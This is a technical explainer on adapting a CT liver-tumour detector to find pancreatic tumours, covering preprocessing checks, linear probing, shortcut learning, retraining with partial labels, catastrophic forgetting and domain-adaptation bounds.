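The tumour remains visible under the liver settings. It differs from the gland by 0.76, compared with only 0.40 under the pancreas settings, because the liver settings spread a narrower range of HU over the scale. Fluid in a widened duct also remains visible, since water lies above the lower limit. A liver detector run unchanged on the pancreas therefore still receives a clear dark spot wherever the scan shows one.

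The patch size could also matter because an adult pancreas is roughly 15 cm long and lies mostly across the body. It can fit within the 179 mm width of the pancreas patch but not the 98 mm of the liver patch, which might contain a widened duct without the tumour that blocks it. Isensee and colleagues note that their liver patch covers only a sixtieth of a typical scan, which can make it hard even to tell liver from spleen. By the same calculation, the pancreas patch covers about a thirteenth.

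Neither difference is likely to produce a score of zero. In the cross-organ test, all the networks used the same wide brightness limits and patch size, and only those trained on the pancreas could find its tumours. With these limits, normal and inflamed fat also remain distinguishable, at 0.18 and 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Networks also tolerate moderate changes in brightness, because training usually includes random brightness changes. nnU-Net multiplies a patch's values by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3 in 15 per cent of cases, and separately applies a contrast factor between 0.65 and 1.5, also in 15 per cent of cases. A somewhat unsuitable setting should therefore lower the score gradually.

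A large error in the HU values can still produce an empty mask. Many CT files store HU values with 1,024 added, so that water is 1,024 instead of 0. If a program doesn't subtract this offset, all soft tissue exceeds the upper liver limit of 201 HU and is set to the same value, 2.58. The network then receives an image in which the organs are blank. Known liver tumours in the test would reveal this mistake, because the detector would miss them too.

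### Disease signs and contrast phase

A liver-tumour detector is not trained to recognise indirect signs of pancreatic cancer, such as a widened duct. These signs matter most for tumours that match the pancreas in brightness, which make up about 27 per cent of the smallest tumours according to Elbanna and colleagues. The detector also misses almost all of the other small tumours, which differ visibly from the pancreas, so its lack of training on indirect signs can explain only part of the failure.

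Some liver tumours are also almost as bright on CT as the tissue around them. Alkhadrawi and Mahmoud's network missed a large one that measured 121 HU in liver tissue at 122 HU. Networks trained on the pancreas may also not interpret a widened duct as a radiologist would. In one case shown by Chen and colleagues, the network marked the duct itself as tumour and missed the real tumour, which had blurred borders. This is only one example, but such a network may well detect many pancreatic tumours without having learned that a widened duct is a sign of a tumour.

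Contrast phase is a more plausible source of partial losses. In *How Well Do Generalist CT Foundation Models Differentiate Liver Tumors?*, Yamagishi, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) measured its effect on RADAR, a general CT model trained on about 400,000 abdominal examinations. When sorting liver tumours into four types, RADAR was right in 54.4 per cent of cases on portal venous scans but in only 30.8 to 41.6 per cent on the other three phases. Classifying tumours is a different task from detecting them, but a loss of this size would matter in either.

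Contrast phase is unlikely to explain the zeros in the cross-organ test, because the Decathlon pancreas scans were timed much like the usual scans for liver metastases. A hospital can check its own scans by sorting the results by phase. If the detector finds some pancreatic tumours in one phase and none in another, phase is part of the problem.

### A diagnostic sequence

These checks need a fixed set of scans, perhaps 30 with known pancreatic tumours, 30 with a healthy pancreas and 20 with liver tumours. The liver cases show whether a change has damaged the detector. Several are needed because even a working detector misses some. Alkhadrawi and Mahmoud's network marked no tumour voxels correctly in 16 of 118 patients with liver tumours.

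Every step should use the same scans, because in a small trial a change of scans can easily look like an effect of the setting. In a separate test on two-dimensional images, Alkhadrawi and Mahmoud saw a difference of 0.05 in Dice score between two designs, which looked statistically significant over three runs but disappeared when they kept the split between training and test images fixed.

| Step | If pancreatic tumours now appear | If they do not |
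|---|---|---|
| Remove the organ mask, the largest-piece rule and any crop | The rules deleted or excluded them. Count the false alarms that the rules were also hiding. | The network itself does not mark them. |
| Change the brightness constants | Preprocessing contributed. Retrain with wider limits. | If liver results hold up, the constants are not the main cause. If they collapse, the test is inconclusive. |
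| Lower the threshold | The network responds to tumours, but too weakly. Check whether healthy glands respond as strongly. | The final output contains little usable information about them. |
| Train a small classifier on the frozen features | The encoder still carries useful information. Retraining the last layers may be enough. | The encoder probably needs retraining or replacing. |

Changing the constants is a rough test, because the network's weights were fitted to the old scale. Under the liver settings, liver tissue at 100 HU becomes 0.02 and a tumour 32 HU darker becomes −0.80. Under the pancreas settings they become 0.29 and −0.13, so the gap between them shrinks by almost half. The detector may miss liver tumours it found before. A fairer test, which takes more computation, is to retrain the liver network with wider limits. Chen and colleagues in effect did this, and their liver networks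 still failed on the pancreas.

Lowering the threshold deals with a different possibility. Because the most likely label wins, a tumour probability of 0.30 loses to a background probability of 0.60. Instead of trying one lower threshold after another, an engineer can compare the highest tumour score in each known tumour with the highest score in a region of similar size in a healthy pancreas. A useful summary is

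AUC = P(score in tumour > score in healthy pancreas)

with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means that the scores do no better than chance, and lowering the threshold will then add false alarms about as readily as tumours. An AUC of 0.9 means that the network separates the two fairly well but on too low a scale, so a new threshold might rescue part of its performance. The comparison should use the raw scores, because very small probabilities can all round to zero.

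Chen and colleagues report results only from final masks, so we don't know whether their liver networks gave pancreatic tumours slightly higher scores than healthy glands. The threshold can matter a great deal after a change of hospital. Li and colleagues, for example, needed values from 0.1 to 0.9 for their three sources. There is no comparable evidence for a change of organ.

The last step looks inside the network. The encoder turns each region of the scan into a list of numbers, called features. An engineer freezes the encoder's weights and trains only a small classifier on these features, a method known as linear probing:

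p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·f + b))

Here f is the list of features, w is a list of new weights, b is a constant and p is the estimated probability of a tumour. Each feature can be an average over a patch of pancreas with or without a tumour.

Yamagishi and colleagues show that a model's features can contain useful information that its normal output leaves unused. In 517 patients from a single hospital, RADAR's existing outputs misclassified 129 of 421 malignant tumours as haemangiomas, which are harmless growths of blood vessels. A linear classifier trained on RADAR's frozen liver features made that dangerous mistake five times and raised overall accuracy from 54.4 to 79.9 per cent. The classifier used features from all four contrast phases while the original output used one, but the improvement was similar when the classifier used the portal venous phase alone.

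A second general model, Merlin, gained 19.2 percentage points in accuracy on three malignant types, compared with 25.5 for RADAR on its four types. Both models had trained on varied abdominal scans, so their features are likely to be broader than those of a network trained only on LiTS. A hospital shouldn't expect the same gain from its liver detector, but it can get an indication, with little effort, of whether to retrain a small part of the network or all of it.

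The results of this step are easy to misread in small trials. A linear classifier with 256 features, the number RADAR supplies for the liver, can normally separate 60 scans perfectly even when the labels are random, so only its accuracy on patients left out of training is useful evidence. Yamagishi and colleagues trained on four-fifths of the patients, tested on the remaining fifth and rotated the groups. They also chose the strength of the penalty on large weights using the training patients alone. As a control, an engineer can repeat the test with an encoder whose weights are random. If that does equally well, the liver training contributed nothing. Poor accuracy is less conclusive, because the features may hold information that a linear classifier can't extract.

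### Shortcut learning and underspecification

The small classifier can also succeed for the wrong reason. Every patient in the Decathlon pancreas set has a mass, so the healthy scans must come from another collection. If the two collections differ in scanner or contrast timing, the classifier can separate them without using the tumours.

Researchers met this problem earlier in chest X-rays. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech et al., 2018) showed that a network could almost perfectly identify which hospital system an image came from. Pneumonia was far more common in one system than in the other, so recognising the source helped to predict the disease. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) showed a similar weakness in networks that appeared to detect COVID-19.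 The networks relied partly on features outside the lungs, such as the markers that staff place on an X-ray, and did much worse on images from other hospitals.

The general problem is usually called shortcut learning, a name it got from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). A shortcut is a rule that works on the standard test but fails under conditions where the intended rule would still work. "A dark spot inside the liver" is a shortcut only if the goal is to find tumours anywhere. For the LiTS task it is close to the correct rule, and a network that follows it does what its developers asked. The liver detector therefore differs from the chest X-ray networks, which made errors on the disease they were built to find.

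D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) described a related problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Networks that differ only in the random numbers used to start training can score equally well on ordinary test data and still behave differently under new conditions, because the training data does not determine which rule each network learns. If this alone explained the missed pancreatic tumours, some liver networks should by luck have learned a rule that also works on the pancreas. But each of the three designs that Chen and colleagues tested found fewer than 3 per cent of the tumours, and each figure probably pools five separately trained networks. This consistent failure suggests that the liver data and its labels favour an organ-specific rule.

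Recent studies still leave it unclear what a network relies on. Yamagishi and colleagues did not examine what their classifier based its decisions on, and they say it may have used shortcuts unrelated to the tumour. In the kidney study, de Boer and colleagues could not attribute the lower scores in children to any single difference, because disease, anatomy, scans and labelling rules all changed together. A hospital can reduce the risk of being misled by shortcuts in its own trial by taking tumour and tumour-free patches from the same patients, choosing tumour-free patches away from the tumour and any widened duct, and testing the classifier on scans from a hospital that supplied no training data.

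## Retraining on pancreas scans while keeping the liver working

If a liver detector still misses pancreatic tumours after engineers switch off its organ rules, they usually retrain it on labelled pancreas scans. Much of this work is routine, and tools such as nnU-Net automate part of it. The harder decisions are which weights to start from and whether the new detector should also replace the old one on liver scans.

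### The retraining procedure

The training scans should come from the same scanners and contrast phases that the detector will be used with, and should include healthy pancreases as well as tumours. A mismatch between training and test scans can sharply reduce accuracy. In *Role of Image Acquisition and Patient Phenotype Variations in Automatic Segmentation Model*, Kline, Ramanathan and colleagues (2023) trained nnU-Net on 100 contrast scans of healthy people, then tested it on non-contrast scans of patients with polycystic kidney disease, which fills the kidneys with cysts. The Dice score for the right kidney was 0.04, compared with 0.97 after training on 100 scans of the same kind as the test scans. Training on a mixed set of 100, only a quarter of them of that kind, gave 0.96, so variety barely lowered the score. The task was to outline organs, though, and tumour detection may be more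 sensitive to the choice of training scans.

Before training, the engineer divides the patients into groups for training, validation and final testing. All scans of one patient belong in the same group. Otherwise the test includes anatomy from the training set.

Labelling is usually the most expensive step. In *Multi-Scale Coarse-to-Fine Segmentation for Screening Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma* (2018), a radiologist needed an average of 20 minutes to outline a normal case and 40 minutes for an abnormal one. At 40 minutes each, 50 tumour scans take about 33 hours and 344 take about 230. *Report Supervision* (Bassi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger collection at Johns Hopkins Hospital, with 3,488 scans of labelled pancreatic tumours, which took eight radiologists five years and cost millions of dollars. At 30 minutes each, the paper's upper figure, drawing the outlines would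 take one person about 1,750 hours, or roughly a working year. The rest of the effort presumably went into finding cases, confirming diagnoses and checking outlines, so a budget based on drawing time alone will be too low.

A network can speed up labelling scans by drafting outlines for people to correct. Li, Yuille and Zhou (2025), in *How Well Do Supervised 3D Models Transfer to Medical Imaging Tasks?*, used this method to build AbdomenAtlas 1.1, a set of 9,262 CT scans with 25 labelled structures. They estimate that fully manual labelling would have taken 247,000 hours. Instead, ten radiologists concentrated on the scans where the drafts looked least reliable, and the networks then trained on the corrections. The set also includes tumour masks, which radiologists checked only by eye, without biopsy results. Drafting helps least with tumours the network misses, because it gives radiologists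 no outline to correct, and these are the tumours a hospital most wants to catch.

The engineer next recalculates the brightness limits, voxel size and patch size from the pancreas scans. nnU-Net does this automatically and uses the results to set the number and shape of the network's layers. These settings have a large effect. Isensee and colleagues found that teams using the same type of network finished throughout the ranking of the 2019 KiTS competition, which had more than 100 entrants. But automatic settings can prevent the engineer from reusing the liver weights, because the new layers may not match the old ones. An engineer who wants those weights has to keep the liver network's layers and choose brightness limits that suit both organs, such as the −175 to 250 HU that Chen and colleagues used.

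After loading the starting weights, the engineer replaces the output layer, which turns the features at each voxel into one score per label. The new layer has outputs for background, pancreas and tumour, and starts from random values. If the decoder supplies 32 features and the old detector had three labels, the old layer held 32 × 3 weights and 3 constants, or 99 numbers. The rest of the network has millions of weights, so replacing this layer discards very little of the earlier training.

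Training then continues on the pancreas labels. When the starting weights come from an earlier model, this is called fine-tuning. Each step changes the weights θ according to

θ_new = θ_old − η ∂L/∂θ

where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Engineers usually keep η small, because large steps can destroy useful features while the new output layer is still close to random. Some also freeze the encoder at first. Randomly placed patches would seldom contain a pancreatic tumour, so the program takes a fixed share of patches from around labelled ones. The computing cost is moderate. From the figures that Bassi and colleagues give, ordinary training of their network takes about 80 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

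The loss on the training scans can keep falling long after the network has stopped improving on new patients, so the engineer regularly tests the network on the validation scans and keeps the weights that did best there. Li, Yuille and Zhou chose weights by the average Dice score over 32 structures, most of them organs. In a pancreas project that average could rise while tumour detection got worse, so tumour sensitivity at a fixed rate of false alarms is a safer measure. A single validation group may also be too small to trust. nnU-Net divides the scans into five groups and trains five networks, leaving out a different group each time, and can combine them in the finished detector.

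### Choosing the starting weights

Random weights are the simplest starting point for training, and nnU-Net uses them by default. A hospital can also start from its own liver model or from a public model pretrained on many organs.

Pretraining has a mixed record in medical imaging. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) tested whether pretraining on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, helps with retinal images and chest X-rays. With around 200,000 retinal images, pretraining raised the AUC of ResNet-50, a large standard network, from 0.964 to 0.967. With only 5,000 images, it raised the AUC from 0.922 to 0.946. A smaller network trained on the same 5,000 images scored 0.936 without pretraining, higher than ResNet-50, and 0.939 with it. Part of ResNet-50's gain therefore seems to have come from pretraining compensating for a network too large for the data. On chest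 X-rays, pretraining helped with some diseases and slightly hurt with others.

Weights learned from CT scans should suit the pancreas better than those learned from photographs. Li, Yuille and Zhou released SuPreM, a family of such models pretrained on the organ and tumour labels of AbdomenAtlas. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *CLIP-Driven Universal Model for Organ Segmentation and Tumor Detection*, pretrained their Universal Model on 14 public datasets. Models Genesis, an older method, needs no labels because the network learns by restoring deliberately altered CT patches. The table gives Dice scores after further training on the target task.

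| Target | Network and pretraining | Random weights | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organs, public TotalSegmentator scans | U-Net, SuPreM | 0.889 | 0.921 |
| Digestive tract, private scans | U-Net, SuPreM | 0.698 | 0.762 |
| Cardiovascular structures, private scans | U-Net, SuPreM | 0.381 | 0.705 |
| Organs, private scans | Swin UNETR, Universal Model | 0.891 | 0.894 |
| Pancreatic tumours, scans from an unseen hospital | MedFormer, Models Genesis | 0.51 | 0.53 |

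The gain from pretraining depends heavily on how well the network does when it starts from random weights. Liu and colleagues report a gain of only 0.003 for organs in their private scans, from 0.891 to 0.894. Li, Yuille and Zhou, using the same type of network on what appears to be the same Johns Hopkins collection, report a gain of 0.131, from 0.773 to 0.904. Most of the difference between these gains comes from the random-weight scores, which may differ because one team trained on fewer scans.

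The evidence is weaker for pancreatic tumours. In the Models Genesis comparison, Bassi and colleagues used 344 scans with labelled pancreatic tumours and kept the network and training settings the same. Pretraining slightly improved the outlines but made detection worse. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.82 to 0.77 at the unseen hospital and from 0.67 to 0.59 in a second test set.

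Li, Yuille and Zhou compared pretraining with organ labels to pretraining without any labels. For ductal adenocarcinoma, the main target, labels raised the Dice score only from 0.533 to 0.536. Scores rose much more for cysts, from 0.415 to 0.494, and for neuroendocrine tumours, from 0.355 to 0.460. Their private collection contains nearly twice as many labelled adenocarcinomas as either cysts or neuroendocrine tumours, which may be why better starting weights helped so little there. The comparison also somewhat favours the labelled pretraining, because AbdomenAtlas already includes machine-drawn masks of pancreatic tumours, though it does not separate these three types.

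Good starting weights seem most useful when labels are scarce. SuPreM needed 512 labelled scans to match a model pretrained without labels that used 1,024, and its advantage grew when only 64 to 256 scans were available. Li, Yuille and Zhou report a similar halving in the number of labelled scans needed for the three types of pancreatic tumour.

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison that includes a liver-only model as a starting point. Such a model is probably a better start than random weights when there are few pancreas scans, because its early layers respond to edges and textures found throughout an abdominal CT. Raghu and colleagues found that the features worth reusing were mostly in the lowest layers. The later layers of a liver model are less promising because its training didn't require it to distinguish pancreas from bowel. The small classifier from the diagnostic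 sequence gives an early hint of how useful those later layers are.

A hospital can choose among the three starting points by training from each on the same scans and comparing the validation results. It shouldn't evaluate SuPreM on the public LiTS or Decathlon training scans, because many of them are in AbdomenAtlas and may have been used to pretrain the model.

### Results with more labelled scans

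Bassi and colleagues trained the same network, MedFormer, on datasets of very different sizes. The table counts a patient as found if the network flags any part of the pancreas, so these sensitivities are not comparable with the per-tumour sensitivities in the cross-organ test.

| Training scans with labelled pancreatic tumours | Test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Johns Hopkins, 50 patients with tumours and 50 without | 62% | 62% |
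| 344 | The same 100 patients | 78% | 88% |
| 926 | Johns Hopkins, small tumours | 86% | 98% |
| 3,488 | University Hospital Basel, 684 scans | 72% | 86% |

Specificity is the share of healthy patients who cause no alarm. The network was only a little better than guessing with 50 tumour scans and considerably better with 344, but the total number of training scans rose too, from 200 to 9,262. The last two rows also use different test sets. All 3,488 tumour scans in the last row came from Johns Hopkins, and the network still missed 28 per cent of the patients with tumours in Basel, so a large collection from one hospital evidently doesn't remove the effect of changing hospitals. The figures are slightly optimistic because each uses the alarm threshold with the best F1 score.

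Outlining the pancreas takes far fewer labels than outlining its tumours. An nnU-Net trained on 50 scans outlined the pancreas with a Dice score of 0.816, compared with 0.818 for one trained on 9,262. A hospital with a limited budget should therefore spend most of its radiologists' time on labelling tumours and leave the pancreas outline largely to existing software.

Even with good data, retraining doesn't make the pancreas as easy to segment as the liver. The Decathlon's withheld test scans provide a common benchmark. Liu and colleagues list these Dice scores from its public leaderboard in 2023.

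| Method | Liver tumours | Pancreatic masses |
|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net | 0.760 | 0.528 |
| Models Genesis | 0.775 | 0.504 |
| Swin UNETR | 0.757 | 0.582 |
| Universal Model | 0.794 | 0.623 |

nnU-Net started from random weights and used only the scans of each task. Its gap between the organs was 0.23, and the Universal Model, which then ranked first, reduced it only to 0.17. Later entries may have passed that score. *FreeTumor* (2025), which adds synthetic tumours to the training scans, reports 0.655 for liver tumours and 0.586 for pancreatic ones. It may have used a different division of the public scans, so its figures don't belong in the same ranking.

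The Dice score may not rise much further, because the Universal Model's 0.623 almost equals the 0.63 agreement between clinicians on Decathlon tumours. A network can exceed that by learning the habits of the people who drew the reference masks, but this does little for patients, who would benefit more if it found more of the small tumours.

### One detector for both organs

A hospital that retrains its detector for the pancreas usually still needs it to find liver tumours. Training one network on LiTS pooled with the Decathlon pancreas set causes problems because each dataset labels only its own organ.

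Take one scan from each collection. Both patients have a liver and a pancreas, and the tissue looks the same in both.

| Tissue | Label in the LiTS scan | Label in the pancreas scan |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy liver | Liver | Background |
| Healthy pancreas | Background | Pancreas |

Suppose the network cannot tell which collection a scan came from, and a share q of the liver voxels it sees has the label "liver". If p is the probability it gives to "liver" and the remainder goes to "background", the average loss is

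L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The slope is zero at p = q, so training moves the probability towards the share of scans that label the organ. With 131 LiTS scans and 281 pancreas scans, each sampled equally often, q for the liver is 131/412, or 0.32. Background gets the other 0.68, so the model labels the liver as background. For the pancreas the shares are reversed, so the pancreas stays in the mask.

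The network may use a scan's contrast phase or sharpness to identify which collection it came from and apply that collection's labelling rule. It could then score well on both collections but behave unpredictably at a third hospital. The labels conflict less often for tumours, where the most likely source of error is unlabelled liver metastases in the pancreas scans.

The standard solution is to leave unlabelled structures out of the loss. Liu and colleagues give each structure its own yes-or-no output and calculate

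L = −Σₖ mₖ [yₖ log pₖ + (1 − yₖ) log(1 − pₖ)]

Here pₖ is the predicted probability of structure k, and yₖ is 1 if the voxel belongs to it and 0 if not. The switch mₖ is 1 only if the dataset labels that structure. Suppose the network gives a pancreas voxel in a LiTS scan a pancreas probability of 0.8. Without the switch, the voxel's "background" label would add 1.61 to the loss, and training would lower that probability even though it is correct. The switch removes this term from the loss. Separate outputs also let the network label a voxel as both liver and liver tumour, which it could not do if it had to choose one label per voxel.

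A detector that assigns each voxel a single class can use a related rule. In a LiTS scan, the label "background" means "anything except liver and liver tumour", so the program adds up the probabilities of every class the label could cover. Suppose the network gives a voxel labelled background probabilities of 0.15 for background, 0.80 for pancreas, 0.03 for pancreatic tumour and 0.02 for liver. The ordinary loss is −log 0.15, or 1.90, while the corrected loss is −log (0.15 + 0.80 + 0.03), or 0.02.

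Both rules discard some useful information. Most LiTS patients have a healthy pancreas, but the network no longer learns from their scans that the bowel beside the pancreas is not a pancreatic tumour. The engineer can recover part of this information by treating every voxel labelled "liver" as a definite negative for the pancreas outputs. The engineer can also use a reliable organ network to fill in the missing outlines, as de Boer and colleagues did for kidneys.

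### Separate and text-conditioned outputs

Some designs keep a shared encoder and decoder but give each dataset its own output layer, or head. *FIVA* (Ukaye, Saeed and Nandakumar, 2025) uses this design to train on five abdominal datasets. Training on a LiTS patch updates only the shared weights and the LiTS head, so the pancreas head is never trained on the patch's "background" label.

The program can miss a tumour when it merges the heads. Suppose that on a pancreatic tumour the pancreas head gives 0.70 to "tumour" and 0.30 to "background", while the liver head gives 0.95 to "background". Averaging the two heads gives 0.63 for "background" and 0.35 for "tumour", so the program labels the tumour as background. Ukaye and colleagues reduce the weight of the background score according to how uncertain the network is. For a two-organ detector, it is simpler to ignore the liver head's scores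 outside the liver.

The Universal Model replaces fixed heads with heads that depend on text. Its text component comes from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, which turns a phrase into a list of numbers. Phrases with related meanings get similar lists, so "liver tumour" lies close to "liver". For each structure k, a small network (MLP) takes the list wₖ together with a summary f of the scan and calculates the weights of that structure's head:

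θₖ = MLP(wₖ ⊕ f)

The symbol ⊕ means the program joins the two lists end to end. The head then applies three small convolutions to the image features and produces the yes-or-no probability for each voxel. To add an organ, an engineer needs both a new phrase and labelled scans to train the network.

Liu and colleagues raised the average Dice score over all structures from 0.704 to 0.761 by replacing plain numerical codes with CLIP text. The score depended on the wording of that text. A template that mentioned computerised tomography gave the best result, while "A photo of a", followed by the structure's name, gave only 0.735.

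Pooling seems to reduce false alarms while slightly lowering sensitivity. Liu and colleagues found that nnU-Net, trained on each organ separately, detected 94.4 per cent of patients with liver tumours at a specificity of 75 per cent, while the Universal Model detected 88.9 per cent at a specificity of 95 per cent. These percentages are consistent with a test of 36 patients with tumours and 20 without, in which the Universal Model would have missed two more patients and raised four fewer false alarms. For the pancreas, nnU-Net had a sensitivity of 95.2 per cent and a specificity of 88.8 per cent, compared with 94.0 and 91.3 per cent for the Universal Model. The healthy scans came from different collections than the tumour scans, so some of the models' apparent accuracy may come from differences between the collections.

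Bassi and colleagues tested the effect of sharing a model between organs more directly, by comparing a model for pancreatic tumours alone with one for both pancreatic and kidney tumours. Both models were also trained on written radiology reports. The pancreas-only model had an AUC of 0.98 at Johns Hopkins, against 0.92 for the shared model, and 0.91 against 0.90 on the larger test set. Adding a second organ therefore lowered the AUC modestly at most, although nobody has shown that the same holds for liver and pancreas.

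### Forgetting the liver

Fine-tuning on pancreas scans alone usually ruins the liver detector, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Nothing in the new loss rewards correct liver labels, so the weights drift away from the values that made the detector work. If the pancreas scans also label the liver "background", training teaches the network not to identify it. *Continual Learning for Abdominal Multi-Organ and Tumor Segmentation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that a network fine-tuned on new organs forgot the old ones completely, but gives no figures for that preliminary test.

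The old network then labelled the old organs in the new scans, and training used these machine-made labels together with human labels for the new structures. The table shows Dice scores for a Swin UNETR trained this way, first on seven abdominal structures, then on the digestive tract, and finally on blood vessels.

| Organ | After first training | After digestive tract | After blood vessels |
|---|---|---|---|
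| Liver | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.936 |
| Gall bladder | 0.827 | 0.446 | 0.457 |
| Pancreas | 0.829 | 0.527 | 0.437 |

The pancreas score fell by almost half, while the liver score fell only slightly. This may be partly because small errors in the machine-made labels matter more for a thin organ. The pancreas also touches the stomach and bowel, which the network was learning at the time. In another experiment, where liver tumour was the only new structure, the pancreas score fell only from 0.826 to 0.812.

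These scores are for whole organs, and a detector could still outline the liver almost perfectly while missing many tumours it used to find there. Published figures for liver-tumour detection before and after training on the pancreas are hard to find, so a hospital has to measure the change itself by running the retrained detector on its old liver validation scans and counting the tumours that only the old detector found.

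Training a network to retain what it has learned can also make it harder for the network to learn new tasks. In the experiment that added liver tumours, Zhang, Li and colleagues compared four methods, including ILT and PLOP, which make both the new network's internal features and its labels resemble those of the old network.

| Method | Liver, after adding tumours | Liver tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-made labels only | 0.935 | 0.456 |
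| ILT | 0.960 | 0.335 |
| PLOP | 0.959 | 0.362 |
| Machine-made labels, separate text-conditioned heads | 0.955 | 0.466 |

ILT preserved the liver outline best but learned the tumours worst. Separate heads gave the best compromise, and each head added only 0.12 billion operations to a network that needs about 660 billion. But every method's tumour score is far below the 0.76 that nnU-Net reached on the Decathlon liver test. The tests differ, so the gap is only approximate, but it is large enough to justify caution about adding a tumour class this way.

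The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old liver scans into the new training data. If half the patches come from LiTS and training uses the loss for partial labels, each update is based on both organs. The mixed-data result from Kline and colleagues suggests that more varied training data need not lower accuracy, at least for whole organs. LiTS is public, so replay is easy for a detector trained on it. But a hospital that bought its detector may have no access to the original scans, and privacy rules can prevent the vendor from sharing them.

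Without the old scans, an engineer can penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for the liver. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, uses the loss

L = L_pancreas + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the liver training, and Fᵢ measures how strongly the liver predictions depend on that weight. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is too low, the network becomes less accurate on liver scans, and if it is too high, the network learns little from the pancreas scans. Calculating Fᵢ requires the liver scans, so it must be done while they are still available.

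Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the old weights untouched and trains small additions to them. For a layer with a weight matrix W, the adapted layer uses

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are two narrow matrices. If W is 512 by 512, it has 262,144 weights. With B at 512 by 8 and A at 8 by 512, the addition has only 8,192, or about 3 per cent. Switching it off restores the liver detector exactly, provided the engineer has also kept the old output layer. The restriction may be too tight, however, if the liver features are a poor basis for finding pancreatic tumours. There is also a practical cost, since the program has to process each scan twice, once with the addition and once without.

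A hospital can keep the old liver network and train a separate one for the pancreas. Training the new network then cannot degrade liver detection, and the pancreas network can use its own patch size and brightness limits. Bassi and colleagues needed about 1.2 minutes per scan on a high-end processor, so running two such networks would take under three minutes. Two networks are the safer starting point for the liver and pancreas alone, but a combined detector becomes more attractive as the number of organs grows, or when pooled training clearly reduces false alarms.

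## Working with few or no labelled pancreatic tumours

Bassi and colleagues trained a network on 50 scans with labelled pancreatic tumours, and it did only a little better than guessing. Many hospitals have fewer than 50 such scans. They can usually get scans with labelled liver tumours, from their own files or from the LiTS dataset, and they have a large archive of unlabelled abdominal scans. Several methods try to build a pancreas detector from this material, but most of them help a network cope with unfamiliar scanners or image types, which is not the main difficulty here. The most promising alternative is to add artificial tumours to scans of healthy pancreases and retrain the detector on those.

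### An upper limit on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained on one kind of data should work on another. Their theorem covers yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patch of a scan contains a tumour. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it sets this limit:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here h is the rule the detector has learned, ε_S(h) is its error on the source (liver patches), and ε_T(h) is its error on the target (pancreas patches). The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on both organs that any single rule the network could represent would achieve.

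The middle term measures how far the two sets of images differ. Take any two rules that the network could learn, h and h′, and count how often they disagree on each organ. Then d is twice the largest gap between those frequencies over all pairs of rules:

d(S, T) = 2 max |P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′)|

The proof compares h with the best joint rule, h*. On the pancreas, the error rate of h is at most the error rate of h* plus the rate at which the two rules disagree. By the definition of d, this disagreement rate is at most ½d higher than on the liver. On the liver, the disagreement rate is at most the sum of the two rules' error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the limit.

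To illustrate these terms, suppose half the patches from each organ contain a tumour. Rule A marks dark spots in the liver only, while rule B marks them in both organs. On liver patches, the rules give the same results and are wrong 10 per cent of the time. On pancreas patches, A marks none, while B marks half and is again wrong 10 per cent of the time. The rules therefore disagree on half the pancreas patches and no liver patches, so ½d is at least 0.5. If B is the best joint rule, λ is 0.2, and the limit on either rule's pancreas error is at least 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.8.

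The true error on the pancreas is 0.5 for A, which misses every tumour, and 0.1 for B. The limit is the same for both because they cannot be distinguished using the liver data. When the limit is high, good results on the liver no longer guarantee good results on the pancreas, but a detector may still work there, as B does.

For a real liver detector, λ is probably small. A rule that marks tumours in both organs would contradict the LiTS labels only when a LiTS patient also has a pancreatic tumour, which is rare. The Universal Model detects tumours in both organs with one network, which is further evidence that such a rule exists. The source error is moderate, since Chen and colleagues' liver networks found about three-quarters of small liver tumours. The difference between the images is therefore the most likely obstacle.

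Engineers can get a rough idea of this difference without labels. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell source examples from target examples. If it is wrong on a share e_S of the source and e_T of the target, a simpler relative of d is

d ≈ 2(1 − e_S − e_T)

A classifier that guesses is wrong on half the patches from each organ, which gives a value of 0. One that is wrong on 5 per cent of each gives 1.8, close to the maximum of 2. Liver and pancreas patches should be easy to tell apart, so the value would be high. It would be much lower for tumours cropped from their surroundings, because the classifiers in the organ-naming study could not reliably name the organ from such crops.

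The theorem is more useful as a list of what can go wrong than as a way to predict a number. Its sampling term is

4 √[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m]

where v measures the flexibility of the network, m is the number of unlabelled examples from each organ and δ is the accepted risk that the limit is wrong. Even for a very simple model with v = 10, 1,000 examples and a 5 per cent risk, this comes to about 1.6. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the limit is then meaningless, and a U-Net is far more flexible than that.

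### Why unlabelled scans do not settle the question

Even a cleverer algorithm may not be able to use the unlabelled pancreas scans to choose between rules A and B. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved that no algorithm can guarantee success without target labels unless the two sets of images are similar and one rule works well on both. It is not enough that identical images always have identical labels.

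In their simplest example, source and target points alternate along a line. Every source point has the label 0 and every target point the label 1. No point belongs to both sets, so no point's label changes between them, and the two sets cover the line almost identically. A rule learned from the source still gets nearly every target point wrong. The missing condition is a single rule, among those the learner can choose from, that labels both sets well.

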